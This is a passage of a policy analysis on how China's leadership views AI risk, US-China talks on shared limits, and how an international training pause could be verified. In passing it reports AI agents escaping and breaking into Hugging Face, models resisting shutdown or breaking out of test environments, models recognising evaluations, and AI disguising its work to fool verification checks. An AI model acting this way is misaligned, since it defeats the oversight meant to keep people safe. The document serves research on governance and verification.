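AI Plus covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and international cooperation. Cowhig's summary includes law enforcement and internet governance, so the bodies concerned with control also gain from AI adoption. The ministries' roles overlap in other ways too, as when MIIT helped issue the labelling rules. At the conference in July, the NDRC, MIIT and the CAC each published a separate document on international AI cooperation, which suggests they are also competing for influence.

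Local officials mostly have reasons to favour speed. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) write in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* that the Party judges regional leaders on jobs, business and tax growth, innovation and social stability. Of these, only stability gives them much reason for caution, though worries about jobs could eventually do so too. In surveys by a state think tank, the share of workers who feared that AI might replace them rose from 49% in 2024 to 59% in 2025.

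The adoption targets measure how widely people use AI, and China could probably go a long way towards meeting them with models that already exist. A pause that capped training would therefore threaten AI Plus much less than one that capped use. The science part of the plan is an exception, because it calls for new scientific models and automated research.

The Ministry of Science and Technology has closer links to people who study frontier risk, but Lee too thinks they have far less authority than the security and industrial bureaucracies. If the leadership asked its ministries about a pause now, the best-informed advice on loss of control would probably come from some of those with the least influence.

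The People's Liberation Army wants to build AI into how it gathers information, makes decisions and fights, which it calls "intelligentization" (*zhinenghua*). The term entered military writing more than a decade ago, and the 2019 defence white paper made intelligentization a formal objective. Lee finds little sign in public doctrine of anyone arguing for restraint. Officers may have private doubts about unreliable weapons, but they would be unlikely to publish them. Chen cites the US-Israeli war with Iran as evidence that AI is moving from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one. Someone who draws that lesson will want strong guarantees before agreeing to limit military AI.

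### Four readings of the same words

Specialists offer four main explanations for how China's leaders talk about AI risk. More than one can be true, so it helps to compare what each predicts and which facts fit it poorly.

One explanation is that China's leaders are becoming more worried about frontier risk. If so, we would expect them to raise it at home as well as abroad, raise it more often as Chinese models improve, and eventually write it into binding rules. The first two have happened. Lu recalls that when Chinese models were far behind the frontier, Chinese decision-makers treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem. She sees a more active attitude now that the models are close to the frontier.

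Party publications have also become more direct. In November 2026 the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Sheehan calls this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). A report for the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, contains a similar warning about human survival, according to AI Safety in China.

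No binding rules have followed, and Chen's list is hard to reconcile with this explanation. The *Qiushi* article did not call for slowing down either. Zhipu openly says it wants its next model to be "fully self-training", although self-improvement is what would drive an intelligence explosion.

Chinese leaders' confidence in the state may explain why they do so little about a danger they recognise. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) describes how Beijing might respond to a rogue AI by shutting it down, cutting off the internet and rounding up those responsible. That might well work for a model in a single Chinese data centre, but it would not work for one that had copied itself to servers in ten countries.

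Another explanation is that China uses safety language to win standing abroad. The Jamestown Foundation's *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (2026) describes how Beijing has turned to promoting its approach to AI governance abroad. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China sees the new World AI Cooperation Organization as a bid to compete with the United States over global rules. Dong, who works at Tsinghua, writes in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (2025) that countries and companies promote the accounts of AI risk that suit them.

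Concern for reputation explains Xi's offer of free training places much better than it explains his warning about loss of control. He raised loss of control in the Politburo before he raised it with foreign audiences, and the developing countries he is courting have other concerns. Among more than 1,500 submissions to a United Nations dialogue on AI in July, most groups outside government ranked safety first, while governments gave priority to building up their own AI capacity. Xi could have pleased those governments without mentioning loss of control.

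The third possibility is that "safety" mostly means political control. If so, we would expect strict rules for AI that reaches the public and little interest in models used only inside laboratories. China's binding rules roughly match this pattern, and so does the order of Chen's list. *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang, 2026) argues that debate about AI in China is quiet because of "control, not consent". The absence of public alarm is therefore poor evidence that Chinese people are content with how AI is developing.

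A concern for political control can't easily explain why bodies close to the CAC keep writing about biological weapons and models that resist shutdown, since neither subject is useful for censorship. Xi also appeared to think in November 2025 that AI does more to help the Party control the internet than to threaten it. A leadership that held this view and cared only about control would want more capable models.

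The last explanation is fear of losing technology, either because rivals cut off China's supply or because they take what it has built. These worries fill two of the six places on Chen's list. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan 2024) had already found that Beijing's safety concerns were rising but remained tied to geopolitical competition and technological progress. If this fear drives policy, we would expect China to control what leaves the country, complain about American chip restrictions and resist foreign inspectors. Several people at Chinese laboratories told Graylin that if the United States really cared about safety it would let them have more chips, because developers short of computing power cut corners. They may be right about that, but they would also benefit from having more chips.

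Xi's support for open-source AI seems to count somewhat against this explanation, since anyone can take an open model. But the slogan he used at the conference dates from 2017, and ASPI's Alex Colville thinks it is vague enough for Beijing to stop releasing frontier models without contradicting it. The warning about loss of control counts more strongly against the explanation, because a model that won't shut down is dangerous even if nobody has stolen it.

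Graylin and Triolo attended the same conference in July and came away with nearly opposite views. Graylin heard from people close to the regulators that "safety" in practice means security and control of information. Triolo called Xi's remarks groundbreaking and saw *anquan* beginning to include loss of control over AI and weapons of mass destruction. Both are probably accurate about the people they met, since Graylin's account relies more on regulators and company laboratories and Triolo's more on safety institutes.

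Political control very likely still comes first for the leadership, since it shapes the rules companies must obey and is first on the security minister's list. Concern about frontier risk ranks lower, but it best explains the change in 2026, when Xi began to talk about loss of control. For now, Graylin expects proposals about loss of control to gain little support in Beijing. He thinks joint work against people who misuse AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks has better prospects.

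China's climate policy offers a way to tell whether its leaders' concern about a risk is sincere or just convenient. Chan (2026), in *How China became climate-pilled*, accepts that China built up clean energy partly because it imports so much oil and gas. But energy security can't explain why China is also trying to move away from coal, which it has in abundance, or to cut emissions from steel and cement. Chan concludes that Chinese policymakers really believe in climate change, and argues that AI safety will likewise need to become a domestic priority rather than a foreign demand.

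The equivalent of giving up coal would be an order that none of the other three motives could explain. For example, Beijing might stop a company from training a model because the model kept disabling its own off switch, even though it had spread no rumours, had not impressed foreigners and had never been used outside the company. No such order is publicly known.

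## How has China responded to proposals for shared limits?

No government has publicly offered China a mutual halt to frontier development, so China has never had to accept or refuse one. It has responded to weaker proposals, including summit declarations and an American executive's call in September 2026 for the whole field to slow down. The table separates what both governments put on record from what only one of them said.

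| Date | Occasion | On record from both governments | Said by one side only |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley summit | Frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm | – |
| May 2024 | Geneva talks | AI brings opportunities and risks | Complaints about misuse (US) and chip controls (China) |
| November 2024 | Lima meeting | Humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons | – |
| July 2025 | Global AI Governance Action Plan | – | China's proposals for cooperation and a new world body |
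| May 2026 | Beijing summit | The two governments will talk about AI | Trump: some guardrails are desirable, but hard to agree while competing |
| July 2026 | Founding of WAICO | – | China and its partners will share AI; the US is not a member |
| September 2026 | Washington summit | A regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Trump: China also wants to leave AI as it is |
| November 2026 | Shenzhen meeting | No known text on AI limits | Bessent: humans must take part in military decisions made with AI |

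Nothing in the third column would stop a training run.

### What China signed before 2026

China signed a declaration on frontier AI at Bletchley Park in Britain, along with the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union. The signatories recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and promised to study the risks together. The signature shows that China acknowledged frontier risk early, but it does not show that China would accept a limit, because signing required no sacrifice.

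At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries, including the United States, and the European Union agreed to work towards shared thresholds for severe AI risks. China attended but did not sign. In Paris nine months later, China signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, which the United States refused to sign. The Seoul text was much closer to a shared limit, so China's failure to sign it is stronger evidence against reciprocity than its Paris signature is in favour.

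The Biden administration also had to push for direct talks. One speaker in ChinaTalk's discussion recalls that China at first gave the Americans "a cold shoulder", partly out of anger at export controls. Beijing changed its mind once it saw that other countries expected the two powers to lead and that talking had little downside.

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 to discuss AI. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* says the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese team, supported by the Cyberspace Administration of China and other agencies. Both sides called the meeting constructive, but they issued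 no joint statement and started no joint project. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, writes in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that past efforts have turned into "energetic airings of grievances".

Six months later, in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. This is the most specific limit on AI that both countries have accepted. It was easy to accept because neither government wanted a machine to launch its missiles. Neither can check what software the other has installed, and the limit still allows AI to analyse warnings and recommend targets. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University wants more detailed rules but considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

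In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang presented China's own proposal, the Global AI Governance Action Plan, in Shanghai. Its 13 points call for testing and grading risks and sharing information about threats, as well as for more computing infrastructure, open-source cooperation and help for developing countries. The plan does not propose a cap on capability or training compute.

### The May summit and the terms Chinese experts set

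At a summit in South Korea in autumn 2025, Xi told Donald Trump that the two countries had "good prospects for cooperation" in AI, according to AI Safety in China. Their governments had not formally discussed AI risks since Geneva. In May 2026, Trump visited Beijing, and China's foreign ministry announced that the two leaders had agreed to start an official AI dialogue.

The White House was slower to confirm it. Trump told Fox News that he wanted some guardrails, but that it was "a little hard" to set them up "when we are competing with each other". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the talks more narrowly, as a way to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. The two governments could agree on that and keep racing, since neither would have to give up any of its own models. China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had suggested a broader "race to the top" on safety in which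 both sides "check brakes before setting off".

Chinese specialists published their own terms that week. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua called a sweeping framework unrealistic and recommended narrow projects, such as joint exercises and technical exchanges on evaluation. She warned that one country might mistake another's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University listed reciprocity as her first principle, by which she meant exchanging incident reports and testing methods. She wrote that China would not let the United States alone define the rules, and she wanted to keep "AI security" from becoming an excuse to restrict open-source models, cloud services or scientific exchange.

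The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank with close ties to the state, argued that losing control of AI could set off nuclear, biological and financial crises, and that only China and the United States had the means to lead a response. But none of the proposals that AI Safety in China summarises includes a limit on training.

Trivium China's *US-China AI safety talk comes with conditions* (2026) reports that the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, welcomed cooperation on 1 June but attached conditions. Bessent had expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to happen. Junmin Wang, a sociologist writing in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, called the summit "almost unfruitful" on science and technology.

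### A world body without the other AI power

While the United States and China were arranging their dialogue, China set up WAICO, the organisation that Li had proposed a year earlier. It began in July 2026 with 29 member countries, none of them a major Western democracy. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes WAICO as China's offer to share AI with developing countries so that a few American companies don't dominate it.

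A pause agreed inside WAICO would bind only one of the two countries that matter most, China. Many members are also more interested in getting AI than in limiting it. Pakistan, a founding member, told the United Nations Security Council in September that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". China would find it awkward to propose strict limits to these members, though it could use the organisation to win wider support for limits it had already agreed with the United States.

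### What Amodei asked of China

The most direct test so far came on 12 September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay calling for slower progress. His reasons were that AI had started to speed up its own development and that the escaped OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had behaved like a devoted collective. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

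The plan has three steps, and the last is the one that involves China:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators continuing access, much like that of an employee. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as possible, while taking the problems of verification seriously.

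Amodei proposed pacing rather than a pause, to give companies enough time to make models safe and outsiders enough time to confirm it. The essay says that pacing "does not mean halting model training".

On the second step, Bauschard (2026) explains in *The Race to What?* that Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China, because otherwise Chinese projects would overtake them. Amodei hoped to gain "an extra year or two". If the American lead is about six months, it could provide at most six months of that. The other 6 to 18 months would have to come from an agreement with China or a longer lead.

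Amodei's essay says that global pacing "will require cooperation with China". It also urges Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of foreign data centres. The extra time would therefore come either from China agreeing to slow down or from China being unable to keep up. An American who believes, as Amodei does, that a Chinese lead would put the world in "grave danger" can defend the restrictions as insurance in case talks fail, but in Beijing the proposal looked like a request that China help bring about its own defeat.

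Bauschard mostly accepts that the United States must keep up with China, but he thinks Amodei neglects how China would react to a very large American lead. He cites a 2025 warning that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to human-level AI, they might move against Taiwan or sabotage the American effort before the advantage became permanent.

### "Fearmongering" in context

Two days after the essay appeared, a reporter asked about it at the Chinese foreign ministry's regular press conference. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that all parties should work together on AI and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance and serve nobody's interest, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

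Guo did not mention a slowdown in the remarks that ABC News reports, although people often summarize them as China calling a slowdown "fearmongering". The essay had called for curbs on China as well as slower progress, so Guo may have been objecting to fear of China rather than fear of AI, and may have left this ambiguous on purpose.

The week before, American security agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to copy the abilities of American models by training on their output. China's commerce ministry dismissed the accusation as groundless, then called Amodei's essay further proof that the United States wanted "technological hegemony in AI". Stan (2026) observes in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the ministry treated an executive's personal blog post as if it were White House policy.

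The state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. It also interviewed three Chinese researchers, who mostly attacked the motives and terms of the proposal. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, accused Amodei of wanting China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao, who had recommended joint exercises in May, pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

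Chinese officials did not reject Amodei's account of the danger. On the day Guo spoke, TC260 published the third version of its framework, which warned about AI that improves itself and models that break out of test environments, the two developments that had alarmed Amodei.

### What the Washington summit produced

Before Guo replied, Trump had dismissed calls for the government to slow AI down, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". Lee recounts that Trump also called efforts to constrain the technology a "sick conspiracy" that would only benefit China. On 22 September, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

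Two days later, shortly before meeting Xi in Washington, Trump posted that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is". He claimed that China took the same position and added that "our guardrail is the DOJ" (the Department of Justice), Roytburg reports.

Standing next to Trump a few hours later, Xi said that the two countries had the ability and responsibility to ensure that AI is "always under human control", but he did not repeat the claim about China's position. Roytburg notes that his wording closely matched speeches at the Security Council the day before. But the phrase had been in Chinese documents since 2021, so Xi had little need to borrow it. His statement doesn't contradict Trump either, since a government can promise human control while training models as fast as it can.

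The summit produced modest agreements on AI, but neither country agreed to slow development. Bessent had met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York that week for what China's commerce ministry called the first AI dialogue, and the United States had proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. On 26 September, both governments said they had agreed to set up a channel for incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House also announced a regular dialogue, with the next meeting due by November.

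A channel for reporting incidents would help with the problem Xiao raised in May. If a Chinese agent escaped and attacked an American power company, Beijing could tell Washington that the attack was an accident. Each government would still decide which incidents to report, so neither could use the channel to verify that the other was keeping to a pause.

China's acceptance of the channel is also mildly encouraging because China agreed to a safety measure without getting easier access to American chips, which its team had come to Geneva to discuss. Jerdén, Tiezzi and colleagues (2026) point out in *CEIAS Considers* that easier access to American technology was one of Xi's main aims, but that the Washington summit brought no relaxation of export controls. China did get a longer trade truce and the prospect of lower tariffs.

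A week before the summit, Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) judged in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* that neither country was ready to slow down but that they still had plenty to talk about. The summit confirmed both judgments.

### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on minimum guardrails and discussed superintelligence without agreeing on what the term meant. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi again called for human control.

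The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed, more specifically, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This would go well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But neither side has explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

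"Involved" could mean that an officer approves each strike, or only that an officer switched the system on. Until China confirms the agreement and both sides define the word, Bessent's account is weaker evidence of a Chinese commitment than the Lima statement, even though the agreement he describes covers far more weapons.

### Scientists who have asked for more

Chinese scientists have gone much further than their government. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between senior Chinese and Western researchers, began in Britain in October 2023. At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, Andrew Yao, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others proposed five red lines. No AI system should:

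- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
- take actions that unduly increase its own power;
- greatly help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks by itself;
- persistently mislead its makers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines.

These were proposals for governments to adopt. Models have since come much closer to some of the lines, as tests of Kimi K3 showed for cyberattacks. At later meetings, in Venice and Shanghai, the scientists discussed how to prepare for emergencies and how to verify that developers were respecting limits.

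Chinese researchers have also signed public appeals. In September 2025, Zeng Yi, who directs the Beijing safety institute, backed a call for governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, a deadline they now look almost certain to miss. A month later, Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. The ban would be stricter than a pause for a set time, because it would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it.

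Yao's signature suggests that the leadership tolerates public support for a halt as well as warnings of catastrophe. But the government has not endorsed the appeal, and it can let famous scientists reassure foreigners without promising anything itself. The dialogues are probably more useful for working out terms. People whom both governments trust have already drafted a list of forbidden capabilities, which the governments could use if they ever wanted one.

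### The American record as China sees it

Chinese officials have reasons to doubt that the United States would match their restraint. Washington pressed for the Geneva talks, then lost interest after Trump returned to office. Geopolitechs describes the new administration as lukewarm about restarting them, and a speaker on ChinaTalk says it began by dismissing AI safety entirely. If China had given something up in 2024 in the hope of more talks, it would have waited two years for the next round.

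Chip controls have continued throughout. Fudan University reports that around the time of the May summit, a US House committee advanced the MATCH Act, which aims to bring allied countries into tighter limits on chipmaking equipment. While the leaders were meeting, Anthropic published *2028*, which argues that democracies must lead in AI and urges America not to make it easier for the Communist Party to catch up. Readers in Beijing who remembered the paper in September would have struggled to see Amodei as a neutral voice for caution. BigGo Finance reports that the United States tightened its chip controls again just before the Shenzhen meeting.

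If the United States wants China to cooperate on frontier safety while restricting its access to computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked in comments to ABC News.

One possible answer is a trade of "chips for safety", in which the United States would ease its export controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. Whichever side acted first would take a risk. If the United States did, China could drop its commitments and keep using the chips, and the extra computing power would make a secret training run easier. If China did, a later president or Congress could restore the controls.

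In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire argues for keeping and tightening the controls. He expects Beijing to negotiate on AI safety in bad faith, and thinks that only narrow talks combined with maximum pressure will change its calculations. The Geneva talks give his view some support. But the more the United States combines safety proposals with pressure, the harder it is to tell whether China is rejecting the proposals or the pressure.

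Some of the American record is encouraging. The United States signed the Seoul statement when China didn't, and it proposed the incident channel. It can also argue that chip controls protect its military position and would be reasonable even without frontier risk. But a Chinese negotiator could accept all of this and still point out that the president has publicly promised to win the AI race.

China's response in September is weak evidence about whether it would reciprocate a pause. Suppose Chinese leaders thought there was a 10% chance that the United States would halt if they did. With the payoffs in the assurance game, pausing would be worth 3 × 0.1, or 0.3, and racing would be worth 1 + 0.1, or 1.1. In that case, China would have raced whether it preferred a mutual pause or wanted to win.

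China is not publicly known to have offered to slow down if the United States did. Because Trump was publicly rejecting limits, China would have run little risk of having to keep such a promise, and the offer would have embarrassed the United States in front of the Security Council. Chinese officials may have thought it would make China look as if it accepted Amodei's terms, or worried that a future American president might take them up on it.

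## Could China's regulatory system help verify a pause?

If the United States and China agreed to a pause, each would have to check that the other had stopped the banned training, which happens indoors on machines that look much the same whether or not the work they are running is allowed. China's ministries hold some records that would help, especially on electricity. But they don't keep a record of training runs, and a foreign government would have to rely on the Chinese government to hand over the records it does keep.

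### What would have to be visible

According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its verification research, governments would need to know where the AI chips are, how people are using them and what the resulting models can do. Chips get most of the attention because 100,000 of them need a building and a large supply of power, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm onto a memory stick.

Much of this research goes back to Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). In Shavit's scheme, chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training, and the developer keeps a full record of the training run. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips and repeat parts of the training to check whether the recorded run could have produced those snapshots. Governments also track chips from the factory so that nobody can secretly stockpile them.

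With random sampling, inspectors would need to examine relatively few chips. If a forbidden run used 10% of a country's listed chips, a random sample of 50 would have a 99.5% chance of including at least one chip used in the run. If it used 1%, a 95% chance would require a sample of about 300. But a sample can't include chips that aren't on the list.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, separates checks on declared computing from the search for undeclared computing. A cheater will try to evade whichever is weaker, so if inspectors would catch 95% of false declarations but only 30% of hidden data centres, the chance of catching the cheater is 30%.

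How hard a pause is to verify also depends on the limit it sets. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which would ban training runs above a compute threshold, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025), by MIRI researchers, proposes the strictest ban, to be enforced by a coalition led by the United States and China.

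Training compute is only a proxy for how dangerous a model is. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) would ideally restrict development based on whether a model is safe, but they use compute instead because the science of AI safety is too immature to define "safe".

### Finding the chips

*Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) divides verification methods into those that need no help from the country under suspicion, those that need its consent and those that need special hardware. Chip inventories mostly need consent, though outsiders can learn a lot from sales records. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It could attribute another 1.12 million only to China in general.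 Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for worldwide.

New chips should be easier to track, because only a few companies can make them. Taiwan's TSMC produces almost all advanced logic chips, and three firms make the fast memory used with them. Huawei's AI chips are an exception because SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer, can make them, so tracking them would require access to Chinese factories. Smuggled Nvidia chips would also be hard to track, because their owners have good reason not to declare them.

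American officials could improve their own records fairly soon. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes checks that could be in place in about a year. They would show whether controlled chips had stayed where they were supposed to be, whether the buyers were legitimate and whether the chips were being used for a prohibited purpose. The same checks could later support an international agreement, but they would miss chips that China makes for itself.

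Satellites can find a large data centre without anyone's permission, mainly because its cooling equipment is visible. A centre with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, draws about 10 megawatts (MW) and fits into roughly 2,000 square metres. Buildings that small rarely have cooling towers, so the towers make it stand out. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below that size. A centre with 1,000 chips is harder to identify because it has the same sort of chillers as a hospital or a hotel, and one with 100 chips fits inside a shipping container.

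Those results apply only when owners aren't trying to hide their data centres. If owners are hiding them, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret centres with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. But the 10 MW figure comes from a single piece of public research, and intelligence agencies can probably do better.

Electricity records could reveal smaller sites because AI chips draw power day and night, unlike an office. Smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines do too, so the records are ambiguous. One estimate is that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide exceed 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 exceed 0.1 MW. Inspectors could realistically visit those above 10 MW.

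### Checking what the chips are doing

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspections of declared data centres as deployable now, though they take a lot of labour and can't be continuous. An inspector can count the chips and compare their serial numbers with a list, but can't tell what a rack is computing by looking at it. A forbidden run could also begin the day after the inspectors leave.

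A pause would probably allow developers to keep running existing models, and software can try to tell whether chips are doing that or training a new one. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that users, or the AI models themselves, might disguise the work to fool this software. Training is also becoming more like running a model. In reinforcement learning, a model generates huge numbers of answers, much as it does when serving customers, and learns from the ones that score well. A method that recognised only older kinds of training could miss much of the work that made GLM-5.3 better at hacking than its predecessor.

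More thorough checks would need equipment. Baker and colleagues describe taps that copy the data passing between chips, and sensors that use power consumption to estimate how much work a data centre has done. Trusted computers would then rerun a sample of the declared work to check whether the declaration was accurate. Engineers could add some of these devices to existing data centres.

Features built into the chips could give the clearest view, but they are the hardest to agree on. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from Oxford, points out that nobody can examine the entire structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. China couldn't be sure that a new Nvidia feature had no hidden purpose, and the United States would have the same problem with Huawei's chips. New chips would also take years to replace the old ones.

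Harack and colleagues see more promise in devices outside the chip, which the two countries could design together and make in older, less secretive factories. A few months of focused work might be enough to build and install them. The devices would record a digital fingerprint of the data passing through them. The developer would later supply the original data in a neutral data centre that both countries had inspected. The fingerprints would prove that the data was genuine, and software would check it against the rules without showing it to anyone.

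Harack and colleagues conclude that governments can't yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing, but probably could within a few years if they made a serious effort. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get round the verification hardware until researchers solve several open problems. A pause that began in 2027 would therefore have to rely mainly on satellites, inspectors, informants and spies.

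Engineers have at least started building verification tools. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, two companies describe their own projects. The hardware firm Amodo has a pilot that taps the traffic on a rack of Nvidia H200s and recomputes some of the work. Lucid Computing runs a testbed of H100 servers where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the failures too. Both projects use Nvidia chips, so success wouldn't prove that the methods work on Huawei's.

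### People who might talk

Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, and they can expose a hidden data centre as easily as a false declaration. Their success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are. If 200 people work on a forbidden training run and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 87%. If fear cuts each person's chance to 0.1%, the overall chance falls to 18%.

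The lower figure is more plausible for China. An engineer who told foreigners about a secret state project would risk prosecution for espionage, and the Ministry of State Security runs a hotline for reporting such people. An agreement could require both governments to protect staff who spoke to inspectors, but engineers would have to believe the promise. Inspectors could instead interview staff and compare their answers for inconsistencies, though a well-rehearsed team might avoid detection.

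### Testing a model without seeing it

A pause defined by capability would also require tests of models that no outsider has used. Developers don't want to hand over the weights, and evaluators often don't want to reveal their questions. A test of whether a model could help make a pathogen may contain dangerous information, and a developer that saw the test in advance could train the model to pass.

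Confidential computing offers a partial solution. A chip runs an agreed program on data from both sides and releases only the result. Newer Nvidia chips already support this. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes a demonstration in which Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the non-profit OpenMined inspected the code together, then ran it on private data from more than one of them. Harack thinks the method is good enough for commercial models but would not rely on it against a determined attack by the United States or China, the two countries a pause would have to satisfy.

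Even a completely private test can mislead if the model recognises that it is being tested, as DeepSeek's often did in Concordia's assessment. Tests also can't measure a model that its developer has kept secret.

### What Chinese institutions could contribute

The table matches each verification method to the Chinese body best placed to help with it. No Chinese agency has offered to do this work for a foreign government, so the second column describes what each body could do.

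| Method | Possible Chinese contribution | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | MIIT and the NDRC could list large computing centres and their equipment | No public register of chips and owners; smuggled and military chips |
| Power monitoring and data-centre approvals | Planning agencies under the NDRC review planned energy use; state grid companies meter actual use | Shows a site's size but not its work |
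| Data-centre inspection | The CAC and the Ministry of Public Security already police network security | No known training in recognising forbidden runs; no foreign access |
| Workload checks | TC260 could write a standard for logging training | No general duty to log or report training compute |
| On-chip mechanisms | Huawei could build them in, under MIIT's direction | Foreigners couldn't confirm that they worked as described |
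| Satellite monitoring | None needed, though China could agree not to hide sites | Small or disguised centres |
| Whistleblowers | A treaty body could set up a protected channel | Nothing of the kind exists |
| Shared evaluations | Model filing gives officials test accounts; CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia have testers | Filing covers public services; other tests are mostly voluntary |

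The information is also scattered. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds no Chinese body that both specialises in evaluating frontier risk and has authority over the ministries involved. The foreign ministry would probably do much of the negotiating, but it can't order the NDRC or the army to share their records. CnAISDA doesn't test models itself, although several of its members do.

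Companies might resist too. Asia Society reports that they pushed back when the National Data Administration tried to inventory their data. Chips are easier to count than data, but competitors could learn almost as much from a list of a company's chips.

The United States has many of the same gaps. CAISI has no power over releases and tests American models only with the companies' consent. A 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, but Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. The US government would struggle today to give China a complete official list of large American training runs.

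### A worked example

Imagine that a pause bans runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more, and that a Chinese company starts one anyway. Its length follows from a simple formula:

Days = total FLOP ÷ (chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation × 86,400)

The data centre has 100,000 chips, each with a theoretical speed of 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. At 35% utilisation, meaning the chips achieve 35% of that speed in practice, it performs about 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations a day, so the run takes about 41 days.

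That speed is close to the 16-bit performance of Huawei's Ascend 910C, the company's main AI chip in 2025. Huawei's specification for the newer Ascend 950 is 10¹⁵ operations per second using 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but often good enough for training. The Ascend 950 would shorten the run to 33 days, or 46 days if Huawei's software achieved only 25% utilisation.

The table assumes 1 kilowatt (kW) of power per example chip, in line with Koopmanschap and Barten's figure for the H100. Huawei's chips need more. Outside analysts estimate that a system of 384 Ascend 910C chips uses about 560 kW, or 1.5 kW each, and the table assumes the same per-chip figure for the 950. Cooling would add to all of these figures.

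| Run | Chips | Days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP, example chip | 100,000 | 41 | 100 MW |
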